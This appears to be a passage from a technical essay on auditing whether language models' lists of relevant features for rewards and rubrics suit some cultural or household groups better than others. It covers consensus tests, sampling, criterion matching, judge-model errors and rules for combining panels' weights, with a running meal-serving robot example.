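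The two larger commercial models relied on simple arithmetic so heavily that their new columns made predictions worse on average. When Küken and colleagues replaced the operations' names with numbers and asked for a random choice, the preference for simple operations disappeared, so the order of the list didn't cause it. They attribute the preference to the combination of the prompt's content and the model. They compared the models with a program, not with people, so hurried human analysts might well share the preference. But all four models had the same task and prompt, so the differences between them must come from the models.

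Asking a model to play an expert does not necessarily remove such habits. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the probability distributions that an expert would give before seeing any data. One task was to estimate typical effect sizes in psychology. Asking the models to play experts in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference. Most models centred their estimates between 0.2 and 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its on 0.5 (by convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium). Other changes to the prompt had some influence. For example, some models became less certain when they played an expert. However, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of task.

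The models also differed in how much evidence it would take to change their estimates. For proportions, they gave beta distributions, whose parameters α and β add up to a number of virtual observations, like the imaginary meals in the earlier example. GPT models consistently gave more confident estimates than Llama models, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave an α of 1,000 or more. These models are now old, and Selby and colleagues asked about quantities rather than features. But a developer who asks a model to list features "as a dietitian" may still get mostly that model's usual list.

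### Why a match does not identify the source

A model can acquire a group's opinions without seeing any of that group's answers. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of teacher models to side with opposite groups, then had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from ordinary test sets, such as school mathematics problems. Smaller student models learned from these answers alone. In every combination of teacher, test set and student, the students of the two teachers differed in the same direction as their teachers. An auditor could find that such a student agrees with Republicans, although its training data contained no political questions. The group's opinions shaped the teacher, but reading the student's training data would not reveal them.

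In other cases, the group may not be the source of the match. Psychologists have found that recommendation letters describe women in more communal terms than they do men, so an auditor might call Gemma's lean towards communion female. The study gives no evidence that women wrote more of Gemma's training text or rated more of its answers than men did.

Some of a model's biases come from chance during training. Itzhak and colleagues trained the same model on the same instructions three times, changing only the random seed, which affects the order of the examples and some of the starting values. Certain biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. No profession, culture or demographic group can explain a difference between those runs. The "machine culture" suggested by the comparison of GPT-4o and ERNIE could include such effects, as well as tendencies that models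 acquire from one another, such as GPT-3.5's neutrality.

A developer who misidentifies the source of a model's assumptions may try the wrong remedy. Suppose a model's lists suit American households best, and the developer responds by recruiting raters from the second household's community. Their ratings should help if the earlier feedback caused the slant and the new raters see answers that differ in serving order. If the slant comes from the base model, correcting it may take very many ratings. The new ratings will do nothing if the prompt allows only features that code can compute from the robot's position.

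## How to audit a model's relevance judgements

Before choosing a remedy, a developer needs to know whether a model's lists of features fit some people better than others. Finding out requires an audit with at least two reference panels, because a poor match with a single panel could mean that the model writes poor lists for everyone.

An explicit list of criteria can be audited directly, because anyone can read it and point out what is missing. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that judges answers one criterion at a time and records a reason for each verdict, partly so that people can check its judgements. An ordinary neural reward model has no such list, so an auditor has to infer which features affect its scores by altering answers one feature at a time, as in the CARB study. This method can only test features the auditor has thought of.

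### Fix the task and the panels

The auditor first records the task, who belongs to each panel and how they were recruited. A label such as "Ethiopian households" is too broad for a panel of ten volunteers from one city. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026), in *Whose Facts Count?*, found an extreme case of such narrow sourcing in SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of factual knowledge. Of its 362 questions about the Global South, 128 concern Colombia, and 117 of those ask when a municipality was founded. One contributor wrote all 117, so a count by country would overstate how well the test covers Colombia.

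The auditor should also settle the prompts, the matching rule and the measures before seeing any results. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, recommend this because small design choices can reverse a conclusion. When GPT-4o had to choose between saving lives in different countries, its answers seemed to favour some nationalities over others, but it always chose a neutral option when given one.

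### Collect the panels' lists first

People should write their lists before they see any model output, since a list written afterwards partly reflects what the model mentioned. Szymanski and colleagues collected criteria both before and after people read chatbot answers, and an auditor can do the same as long as the two sets stay separate.

People's first lists are incomplete, as the business students' were. So in a second round, each person can go through the combined list of features from all the panels, answer yes or no on whether each one matters, and divide 100 points among those that do.

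The weights people state may not be the ones they act on. An auditor can check them against weights estimated from choices, a conjoint experiment or overall ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch used overall ratings: they had teaching assistants' scores for chemistry exams but not the weight of each criterion. Least-squares regression gave weights close to whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores for three of the four questions. Teaching assistants follow a marking scheme, so a family's ratings of its dinners would be much noisier.

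### Check that each panel shares one list

If a panel gives "eldest first" an average weight of 50, all its members may have given it 50, or half may have given it 100 and the rest 0. Romney, Weller and Batchelder's *Culture as Consensus* (1986) provides a test, the cultural consensus model, which estimates whether a group shares one set of answers when the correct answers are unknown.

The test can use the yes-or-no answers from the second round. It assumes that person i knows the group's shared answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. The share of features on which persons i and j agree should then be

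Mᵢⱼ = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2,

where the second term is agreement by luck. Rearranging gives 2Mᵢⱼ − 1 = DᵢDⱼ, so agreement between pairs of people is enough to estimate each person's D. Suppose this corrected agreement is 0.63 between persons 1 and 2, 0.72 between 1 and 3, and 0.56 between 2 and 3. Then

D₁² = (0.63 × 0.72) / 0.56 = 0.81,

so D₁ is 0.9, and the same method gives 0.7 and 0.8 for the other two.

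A bigger panel has more pairs than people, so no set of D's will fit every pair exactly. Factor analysis finds the best fit and shows whether a single pattern accounts for the agreement. A panel passes if the first factor is several times as large as the second and everyone has a positive value on the first.

Romney and colleagues tried this test on answers about 27 diseases from people in a Guatemalan town. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second explained 8%, which clearly passes the test. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the two factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values. People in the town agreed about contagion but not about remedies, so an auditor has to repeat the test for each task.

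A panel can be small if its members know the shared answers well. If their average D is 0.7, nine people are enough to settle at least 95% of yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence. If their average is 0.5, it takes 23 people.

People who say yes to nearly everything can make the test misleading. Two people who each tick 90% of the features at random will agree on 82% of them on average (0.9² + 0.1²), a corrected agreement of 0.64, even though their choices are unrelated. Romney and colleagues point out that measuring agreement by covariance avoids this problem, and in this example the expected covariance is zero. The test also assumes that people answer independently, so panel members should answer alone before any group discussion.

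Romney and colleagues warn that the consensus model does not suit idiosyncratic preferences. Some relevance judgements are idiosyncratic, so a panel that fails the test may have no shared list of relevant features. The auditor then shouldn't present the panel's average as a community's view, but can still compare the language model with individuals or look for subgroups. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) builds on a later version of the consensus model that allows several sets of answers within one panel.

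Simulated people pass the test too easily. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applied it to panels of four personas per country. The panels for all 20 countries passed, and the first factor was typically about 23 times as large as the second, compared with about nine times for the Guatemalans on contagion. The same language model played all four personas, so their answers were hardly independent.

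### Sample the model many times

One list from a model is weak evidence of what it usually lists. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answer options. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separate two sources of such noise. They asked 12 models ten questions about values, using 30 wordings and, separately, ten repeated runs of one wording. For each model and question they calculated

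noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers across repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across wordings, and σ_culture is that of the 12 models' average answers. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question. Despite its name, σ_culture measures differences between models, so the ratio shows whether the questions can tell models apart, not which culture a model resembles.

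Both studies concern opinions. Models' lists of features may vary less, as their choices in summaries did. To check, an auditor can adapt the noise-to-signal ratio by adding the standard deviations across repeated runs and across wordings, then dividing the sum by the average gap in coverage between two panels. If the standard deviations are 10 and 15 points and the average gap is 50, the ratio is 0.5. If the ratio is above 1, a single list can't reliably show which panel the model favours.

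Average coverage across runs is

Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the panel's weight on feature j and pⱼ is the share of runs in which the model lists it. Merging the runs into one long list would hide omissions. If a model lists "eldest first" in one run out of ten, a merged list from ten runs has a 65% chance of including it, but a developer who asks once will probably not see it.

The sample should cover wordings that developers actually use and the languages that the panels speak. *MAKIEval* (2025) found that the cultural items a model names depend on the language of the prompt. ChatGPT's answers about food were similar across pairs of European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, but differed more for other pairs. The auditor should record the model's version and the date, since companies can update a model without notice. The auditor should also count refusals as missing data. In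 Nguyen and Ahmad's study, one model declined two questions in all 30 wordings, and a careless auditor would score those refusals as perfect stability.

The steps above measure what a model states. To find out which features it favors in its choices, the auditor can ask it to choose between descriptions of two meals that differ in only one feature. Khan and colleagues used a similar indirect test, in which models rated cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. The results were no more stable than those from direct questions, and many ratings changed when the model had to give its reasons first. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the indirect test across wordings too, and report its results separately from the lists.

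### Match the items

The next step is to decide which items on the model's list correspond to which items on a panel's. *RubricRAG* does this in both directions. Let c₁, …, cₘ be the panel's criteria, ĉ₁, …, ĉₙ the model's, and s a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. Then

recall = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(cᵢ, ĉⱼ)

precision = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(ĉⱼ, cᵢ).

Recall matches each of the panel's criteria to the closest item on the model's list, so it is low when the model leaves criteria out. Precision matches each of the model's items to the closest of the panel's criteria, so it is low when the model adds items that nobody on the panel asked for. Missed@τ is the share of the panel's criteria whose closest match scores below a threshold τ. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria that are covered, which Zhu and Lazar calculated for the philosophers' criteria. Here a criterion counts as covered if its closest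 match scores at least τ.

The threshold τ can determine the result. When a model wrote medical rubrics after seeing rubrics for similar questions, it missed 2% of the physicians' criteria at τ = 0.1 and 41% at τ = 0.2.

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two criteria match. "Serves the eldest guest first" and "Serves the nearest guest first" differ by one word but favor different meals. "Respects seniority at the table" shares almost no words with the first but could well mean the same thing.

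*RubricRAG* contains a real example about a woman in labour at a small rural health post. The physicians' list gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, and deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure in a prolonged labour. A comparison of words would match these two items, even though they have opposite effects on the score.

In the model's list for the same question, five of the ten items describe good behaviour, such as "Does not downplay the urgency of complications", but wrongly carry negative points. The positive items add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero. A matching program that ignored the signs would count these five items in the model's favour. Across 300 questions, physicians' answers scored an average of −0.035 on lists that the model wrote without examples, compared with 0.366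 on the physicians' own lists. Reversed signs may partly explain the difference.

### Check the model that does the matching

A language model can match by meaning instead of wording, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of medical criteria while keeping the answers the same, which should have reversed every verdict. Verdicts reversed in only 17% of the cases involving Gemma and 32% of those involving Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, found that some judges prefer answers that exactly match a reference text, even when others are as good. In an audit, this bias would favour a panel whose members write the way the model does.

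The other items in the prompt can also affect a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that only a third of samples received fully consistent verdicts when the accompanying criteria changed. The auditor should therefore have the model judge each pair of criteria in a separate prompt.

Rao and Callison-Burch had two models judge the same research reports against 931 criteria written by AI researchers. One judge put the coverage of OpenAI's reports at 62%, and the other put it at 77%. A 15-point difference between panels could therefore come entirely from the choice of judge.

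The judge may also share the slant being audited. A model that leaves out serving order may also accept "serves guests politely" as a match for "serves the eldest first", because it misses the same distinction both times. Agreement from a second model helps only a little. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) notes that this agreement may come from shared training data or cultural biases, and recommends using models from different families and having people check occasionally.

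Models can agree closely with one another and still be wrong about a group. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) ran a consensus analysis on ten models and on survey respondents from ten countries. On attitudes to science and technology, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but their consensus answer matched the human one on fewer than half the questions. The data are about values, and each model answered six times, which adds to the agreement. Even so, agreement among models used as judges doesn't show that they are right about a group either.

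The people who check a sample of the matches should include members of the panel concerned, because they know whether "politely" covers the custom in their homes. The auditor can also add pairs that clearly don't match, such as criteria from a different task, to see how many the judge marks as matches.

### Two panels, one list

For the meal-serving robot, suppose two invented panels have each passed the consensus test, and the model lists a short route, no spills and quiet movement:

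| Feature | Panel A's weight | Panel B's weight | On the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| No spills | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Quiet movement | 20 | – | Yes |
| Eldest first | – | 50 | No |
| **Coverage** | **100%** | **50%** | |
| **Precision** | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | |
| **Missed criteria** | **0 of 3** | **1 of 3** | |

The model misses only one of panel B's three criteria, but that one carries half the weight, so the audit needs weights as well as lists. If the judge wrongly accepted "quiet movement" as a form of respect for the eldest, that single match would raise panel B's coverage to 100% and hide the gap.

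Coverage doesn't measure how much weight the model gives each feature. Suppose the model adds "eldest first" but gives it 1 point out of 100, with 50 for a short route, 30 for no spills and 19 for quiet. Coverage is now 100% for both panels. To detect the mismatch in weights, an auditor can take the smaller of the model's weight and the panel's for each feature, then add these up. The overlap is 50 + 30 + 19 = 99 for panel A and 20 + 30 + 1 = 51 for panel B.

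### Compare the gap with disagreement inside the panels

The model's 50% coverage would mean little if the members of panel B covered only half of one another's criteria. The auditor therefore calculates how much of the other members' combined weights each member's first list covers. The medical study used a similar comparison between models and the range of individual physicians. If the members score between 75% and 100%, the model's coverage is lower than any member's, but if they score between 40% and 90%, it is within their range.

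The gap between the panels needs a separate test, because a model could fall within both panels' ranges and still fit one panel better. The auditor can shuffle people between the two panels at random, recalculate the weights, and see how often the gap in coverage is at least as large as the real one. If this happens often, the real gap may be due to chance in how people were assigned to panels. Small panels limit what this test can show. Six people can be split into two panels of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. With two panels of ten, there are 184,756 possible splits.

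### Retrain the reward and see whose outcomes change

A difference between feature lists matters to people only if it changes what the AI system does. The auditor therefore retrains the reward with each panel's features, keeping the data and training method the same, and compares the resulting behaviour.

Suppose the robot can take a direct route, which serves the eldest last, or go to the eldest first, which earns only 60% of the marks for a short route. Both options are quiet and spill nothing. With the panels' weights from the table, the meals score as follows:

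| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 100 | 50 |
| Eldest first | 80 | 92 |

A reward with panel A's features and weights leads to the direct route, as does one with the model's list and similar weights. A reward with panel B's features and weights leads to the second option. Switching from the model's list to panel B's raises panel B's score by 42 points and lowers panel A's by 20. If the grandmother sat by the door, the gap in coverage would make no difference, so the auditor has to test several seating plans, including some that separate the features.

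These scores are only meaningful if the panels' stated weights are accurate. A better test would have members of both panels rate the meals without knowing which list produced them. Their ratings could also reveal a feature that neither panel nor the model had listed.

For chatbots, an easier first step is to score the same answers with both lists. In *RubricRAG*, scores from lists that a model wrote without examples had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' lists, where 1 would mean the same order. Giving the model rubrics for similar questions as examples raised the correlation to as much as 0.55.

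Different lists of criteria can produce nearly the same overall accuracy. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) ran its method for learning criteria five times with different samples of preference data. Each run produced a different set of criteria, but accuracy on four tests had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Overall accuracy can stay the same while the errors move from one group of people to another, so an auditor should report the results for each panel separately.

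## How to bring in more than one set of assumptions

Suppose an audit finds that a model's list covers everything panel A cares about but only half of what panel B cares about. The developer can prompt the same model differently, consult other models, ask people, or learn from what users choose. Any of these might add "eldest first" to the list. But the developer then has to combine several lists into a reward, and combining them carelessly can drop it again.

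### Prompting one model to answer as someone else

A developer can steer the model with almost no effort by asking it to answer as a dietitian or an Ethiopian host, or by writing the prompt in Amharic. In the studies of opinions and values described earlier, steering mostly had small effects, and naming a group sometimes moved the model's answers further from that group's.

A role can also change an answer's wording more than its content. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had 15 models write metaphors on 12 topics. Telling each model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of variety among that model's texts by 66%. Another language model then sorted the answers by main idea. The number of ideas, counted with less weight on rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. (The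 sorting model couldn't classify many of the poetic answers, so the count may have missed some new ideas.) A developer who collects lists from ten different roles should therefore check that the lists contain different features.

Describing a preference seems to work better than naming a group. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers produced with PRISM participants' own written instructions beat ordinary answers 61.9% of the time, as judged by a language model playing the participants. But a household that can write "serve my grandmother first" has already supplied the missing feature, and steering helps most with households that haven't thought of it. The developer can have the model write lists of features for several kinds of home, then let a real household cross out whatever doesn't apply.

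### Pooling several models

Research on models' errors suggests that different models' omissions are probably not independent, which probably limits how much pooling their lists helps. If omissions were independent and each of five models left serving order off its list 70% of the time, a merged list would lack it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first set and 42% in the second. Random guessing would have produced 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Replacing the weaker models in a pool with stronger ones could therefore make the pool less varied.

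Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two models' errors, then k models are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

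independent ones. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise n above 1/φ, which is about 2.6. People's errors are correlated too, but the same measure gave between 4.0 and 5.8 for the human annotators, depending on the dataset. The models' majority vote was right 77.7% of the time on one dataset, while the best single model was right 84.2% of the time.

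*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%, yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. It would likewise remove "eldest first" if one model in 15 proposed it, while a merged list would keep it. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a legal question can't tell which model is right, but a household that reads "eldest first" on a merged list can recognise it at once, just as the business students recognised objectives they hadn't written down. Pooling is therefore better for drafting a list that people can choose from than for choosing on their behalf.

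Merging models' lists can't recover features that every model omits. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that any method of selecting among models' answers has a maximum accuracy of 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. For lists, if β is the share of a panel's features, by weight, that no model names, then the merged list's coverage is exactly 1 − β.

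Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on a set of mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, over twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but in general, correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each omit half of a panel's features, and no two models' omissions are correlated. The share that all three omit could still be anything from 0 to 25%. To measure that share, the developer needs the panel's own list of features.

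Evidence on open-ended requests is more disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models' answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts. They warn that a group of models may not provide real diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two answers to the same prompt will look alike on this measure, since even pairs that expressed different ideas typically scored about 0.7. This doesn't account for all of the similarity, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. Neither study compared models with people, who might be just as repetitive.

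In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The 750 answers contained 37 different images, 26 of which appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Asking one model for a long list may therefore turn up more unusual features than asking many models for their first choice. These studies measured errors and ideas, not features of a reward, so they don't show how much pooling would raise panel B's coverage.

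### Asking people, and when to ask them

Szymanski and colleagues, who compared criteria from professionals, lay users and models, propose a staged workflow. Professionals write their criteria first, based on the task alone. At the same stage, models check that the list covers everything in the prompt and help people turn vague wishes into statements a judge can apply. Lay users add criteria later, during ordinary usability tests, which avoids the cost of separate interviews. If the budget allows, the professionals then check the system's answers for errors and gaps.

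The order matters, as in an audit, because the lists became more alike once everyone had read the same chatbot answers. For example, a dietitian asked from the start that answers state the cereal's sugar content, while one model added a similar criterion only after reading an answer that mentioned sugar.

Szymanski and colleagues have not yet tried the workflow in a working system or tested whether it leads to more reliable scores. It also has no rule for cases where a model's criterion contradicts a professional's, as happened with the glycemic index. The workflow brings in lay users late because they mostly cared about clarity and layout, while the dietitians knew about food. That suits nutrition better than serving dinner, where the household is the expert on serving order. If household members first give their views when they try out the robot, the developer may already have settled on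 the features.

Community workshops bring such people in earlier. In their workshops on guide canes, drums and other familiar objects, Johnson and colleagues recorded participants' reasons as well as their criteria. For instance, blind participants ruled out wooden walking sticks because mostly sighted people use them. Such reasons can help developers with cases the criteria don't cover. The finished rubrics matched the majority's judgments on over 80% of the workshop pictures, although the same pictures had prompted the criteria.

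The researchers call their decision to drop contested criteria, such as the one about red tape on canes, "value-laden", but its effect depends on the task. A picture passed their test only if it met every criterion, so a ban on red tape would have ruled out every picture of a cane with tape, including those that some participants accepted. Without the ban, canes can pass with or without tape, which is a reasonable compromise. The robot can't compromise this way because someone has to eat first. If the developer drops serving order because households disagree about it, the robot will serve people in whatever order makes its route shortest.

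Workshops are also slow. A global company would have to consult thousands of communities, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't do this. They suggest asking community members to criticise a model's draft, and holding full workshops only where the draft is badly wrong. Community members would probably have caught the requirement that a braille notetaker have a screen. They may be worse at noticing omissions, because people who start from a draft tend to respond to what it contains. Asking them to spend five minutes writing their own list before they see the draft would be an easy precaution.

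### Learning from what users choose

People can also reveal which features matter by explaining their choices. In Peng, Sun and colleagues' *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), a person picks the better of two mushrooms and says which of their six features decided it. The method treats any feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. It then creates new training examples by swapping the two mushrooms' values on those features and keeping the person's verdict. If m unmentioned features differ between the mushrooms, one answer produces 2ᵐ − 1 extra comparisons, or 15 when m is 4.

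For the meal-serving robot, this could distinguish a preference about serving order from one about route length, which more demonstrations could not do. Suppose a household prefers Monday's dinner to Tuesday's "because my grandmother ate first". The robot's route was also shorter on Monday, as it usually is when she sits by the door. The program creates a comparison in which the two dinners swap route lengths and the household still prefers the one where she ate first. This works only if serving order is already one of the recorded features.

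The method helped most when only one of the six features mattered. In a study with 36 people, those who explained their choices did not take significantly longer than those who only chose, and were no more frustrated. Each group had only 12 people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also gave participants formulas for how tasty each mushroom was, so the participants weren't expressing their own tastes.

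The risk is assuming that a feature doesn't matter because people don't mention it. If the robot also spilled soup on Tuesday and the household mentions only the grandmother, the invented comparisons suggest that spills don't matter. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by exchanging only values that appear in the two examples, instead of assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters. They also use a fixed list of features. In a test on booking flights, GPT-4 matched people's explanations to eight listed features, so it couldn't match an explanation that involved anything else. A developer could save unmatched explanations as proposals for new features.

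Reward factorisation doesn't require anyone to name features. Shenfeld and colleagues write person i's reward for answer y to prompt x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + λᵢ₂φ₂(x, y) + … + λᵢⱼφⱼ(x, y).

This method uses a weighted sum, as the robot did, but a neural network learns the J base features φ from many people's choices between the same pairs of answers. Each person has their own weights λ. For a new user, the base features stay fixed, so the program has to estimate only that user's J weights, which takes 10 to 20 choices. It asks about the pair of answers that would reduce its uncertainty most. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 chosen at random.

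In a test with 28 volunteers, the program learned each person's weights from 15 choices and adapted GPT-4o's answers to match. The volunteers preferred the adapted answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In the PRISM comparison, its win rate was 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten, compared with 61.9% for people's own written instructions.

These results show that a few answers from a user can personalise a reward, but the base features still came largely from a language model. For the volunteer study, a language model had simulated 84 users, each with two traits from the researchers' list, such as a taste for short responses. The volunteers' weights could therefore differ only on features that the simulated users' choices had revealed. PRISM's participants had judged different responses, so the researchers added simulated choices there too. They acknowledge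 that the method needs a large set of overlapping choices by real people.

Even with real people, the method could miss rare concerns. It starts by finding the few patterns that explain most of the variation in people's choices, and in the PRISM tests more than six base features added little. Suppose 50 people in 100 care about length, 2 care about serving order, and they all care equally strongly. If the two features vary independently and by similar amounts, serving order accounts for only 1/25 as much variation as length, so it would probably not be among the first six features. The robot could then ask the second household many questions and still not learn why the household was unhappy.

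### Combining the lists

Suppose the developer now has good lists from both panels, with the same weights as in the audit. Only panel A lists quiet movement and gives it 20 of its 100 points, while only panel B lists serving the eldest first and gives it 50.

Keeping only the features on both lists (the intersection) leaves two, a short route and no spills. These cover 80% of what panel A cares about but only 50% of what panel B does, even though the list looks impartial because nobody objects to either feature. Panel B is no better off than it was with the model's original list. The list gets shorter as the developer consults more panels.

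Keeping every feature on either list (the union) gives four features and full coverage for both panels. But as the earlier calculation showed, adding a feature that a household doesn't care about can nearly triple the number of ratings needed. Long lists also let in spurious features. Suppose many panels together produce 40 features and a household cares about three of them. If the developer keeps every feature whose estimated weight passes the usual 5% significance test, about two of the other 37 will pass by chance. Soft masks or small prior probabilities can reduce this problem without removing any feature completely.

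A merged list still needs weights. If one robot has to behave the same way in every home, its developer must decide how to combine the panels' weights, and different rules lead to different dinners. In the audit example, the direct route scored 100 for panel A and 50 for panel B, while going to the eldest first scored 80 and 92. Let q be the share of households that resemble panel B. With the panels' weights averaged in proportion to their numbers, the direct route scores 100 − 50q and serving the eldest first scores 80 + 12q. The two are equal when q = 20/62, or about 32%. Other rules put the threshold elsewhere:

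| Rule | When the robot serves the eldest first |
|---|---|
| Keep only the shared features | Never |
| Let each household vote | When panel B's share is over 50% |
| Average the weights | When panel B's share is over 32% |
| Maximise the lower of the two panels' scores | Always |
| Give each panel its own reward | Only in panel B's homes |

Each of these rules can be reasonably defended, and the panels' lists are the same in every row. At a share of 40%, panel B gets its custom under averaging but not under voting. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to both panels. If the delay barely bothers panel A but serving the eldest last offends panel B, giving each household 100 points understates what panel B has at stake.

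Separate rewards avoid the compromise, but the developer has to know which households belong to which panel. A panel B household loses 42 points if it gets panel A's reward, while a panel A household loses only 20 if it gets panel B's. If the robot can't tell which panel a household belongs to, it should serve the eldest first whenever the chance that the household shares panel B's view is above 32%, by the same calculation as before.

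A surname or nationality is a poor basis for estimating this chance, given how little demographics helped to predict individual choices in PRISM. The developer can instead ask who should eat first, which takes a few seconds. But they can only ask this if someone has already put serving order on the list, so separate rewards still depend on starting with a broad list.

### Choosing the panel

The choice of panel matters as much as the rule. Johnson and colleagues chose communities that members of their team belonged to, which helped them recruit participants and understand the answers. They held every workshop in English. These decisions were sensible for a small study, but they meant that residents of Kerala who don't speak English had no say in what a proper racing boat looks like.

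A panel can also reproduce the slant it is supposed to correct. If the developer recruits from existing customers, and the robot has so far suited panel A's homes, few of panel B's households will have bought one. That alone may bring their share below 32%. If it does, the average supports the direct route, and the next version of the robot will appeal to them no more than the current one.

A purely statistical standard has the same problem. In Kohli's test, the majority of 100 annotators defined the correct answer, so a reading that 40 of them shared still counted as an error. That is reasonable for scoring a reading test, but the same rule applied to serving order would count the second household's understanding of its own dinner as an error.

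No procedure collects everyone's assumptions and combines them neutrally, because someone has to choose whom to ask, in which language, how to treat disagreement and how much each answer counts. The developer can at least publish these choices and the criteria it rejected, so that people who weren't consulted can see what is missing and object.

### The case for a single default list

Given these difficulties, a developer might reasonably keep one list for everyone. A single list is quick to produce. Szymanski and colleagues cite a comparison in which a language model worked about 720 times as fast as human experts, and their own interviews took an hour and a half to cover three prompts. The developer can also test a single list thoroughly, users know what to expect, and two patients with the same symptoms don't get different advice based on guesses about which groups they belong to.

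Expert standards are a better argument than cost against bringing in more sets of assumptions. The dietitians' limits on sugar and their warnings about certain diets rest on knowledge that most users lack. A user drawn to a risky diet should not be able to remove the criterion that rules it out. The research on pooling partly supports this argument, since pooling often gave worse results than the best single model on questions with correct answers.

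These arguments are convincing for features whose importance doesn't depend on whom the system serves. Hot soup burns people in every household. But dietitians learn from their training what sugar does to the body, not how much a 90-year-old should value a longer life over dessert. Even the physicians who helped build a test of medical priorities disagreed about which values a decision involved. And no professional body sets the correct order for serving dinner. On questions like these, a single list gives one group's answer to everyone, and doing so consistently does little to help households that would answer differently.

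A default that models share is also hard to escape. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. Independent, random rankings would have left out only 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some overlap is justified, because some applicants don't suit the job. But the simulation suggests that a household whose priorities one model overlooks might not do much better by buying a robot from another company.

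The cost argument is also weaker than it looks, because defaults can be left open to change. The developer could lock a few features that experts can defend on safety grounds, such as avoiding burns, and let each household change the rest. Households could start from a model's draft merged with features from several panels, and correct it. The developer could then focus the expensive work of consulting communities on tasks where households make frequent corrections or where mistakes do serious harm.

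Cases that fall between safety and taste are still hard. Suppose a family's custom is to serve the men first, and a daughter objects. No dietitian can settle this, and whoever answers the robot's set-up question may well be one of the people served first.
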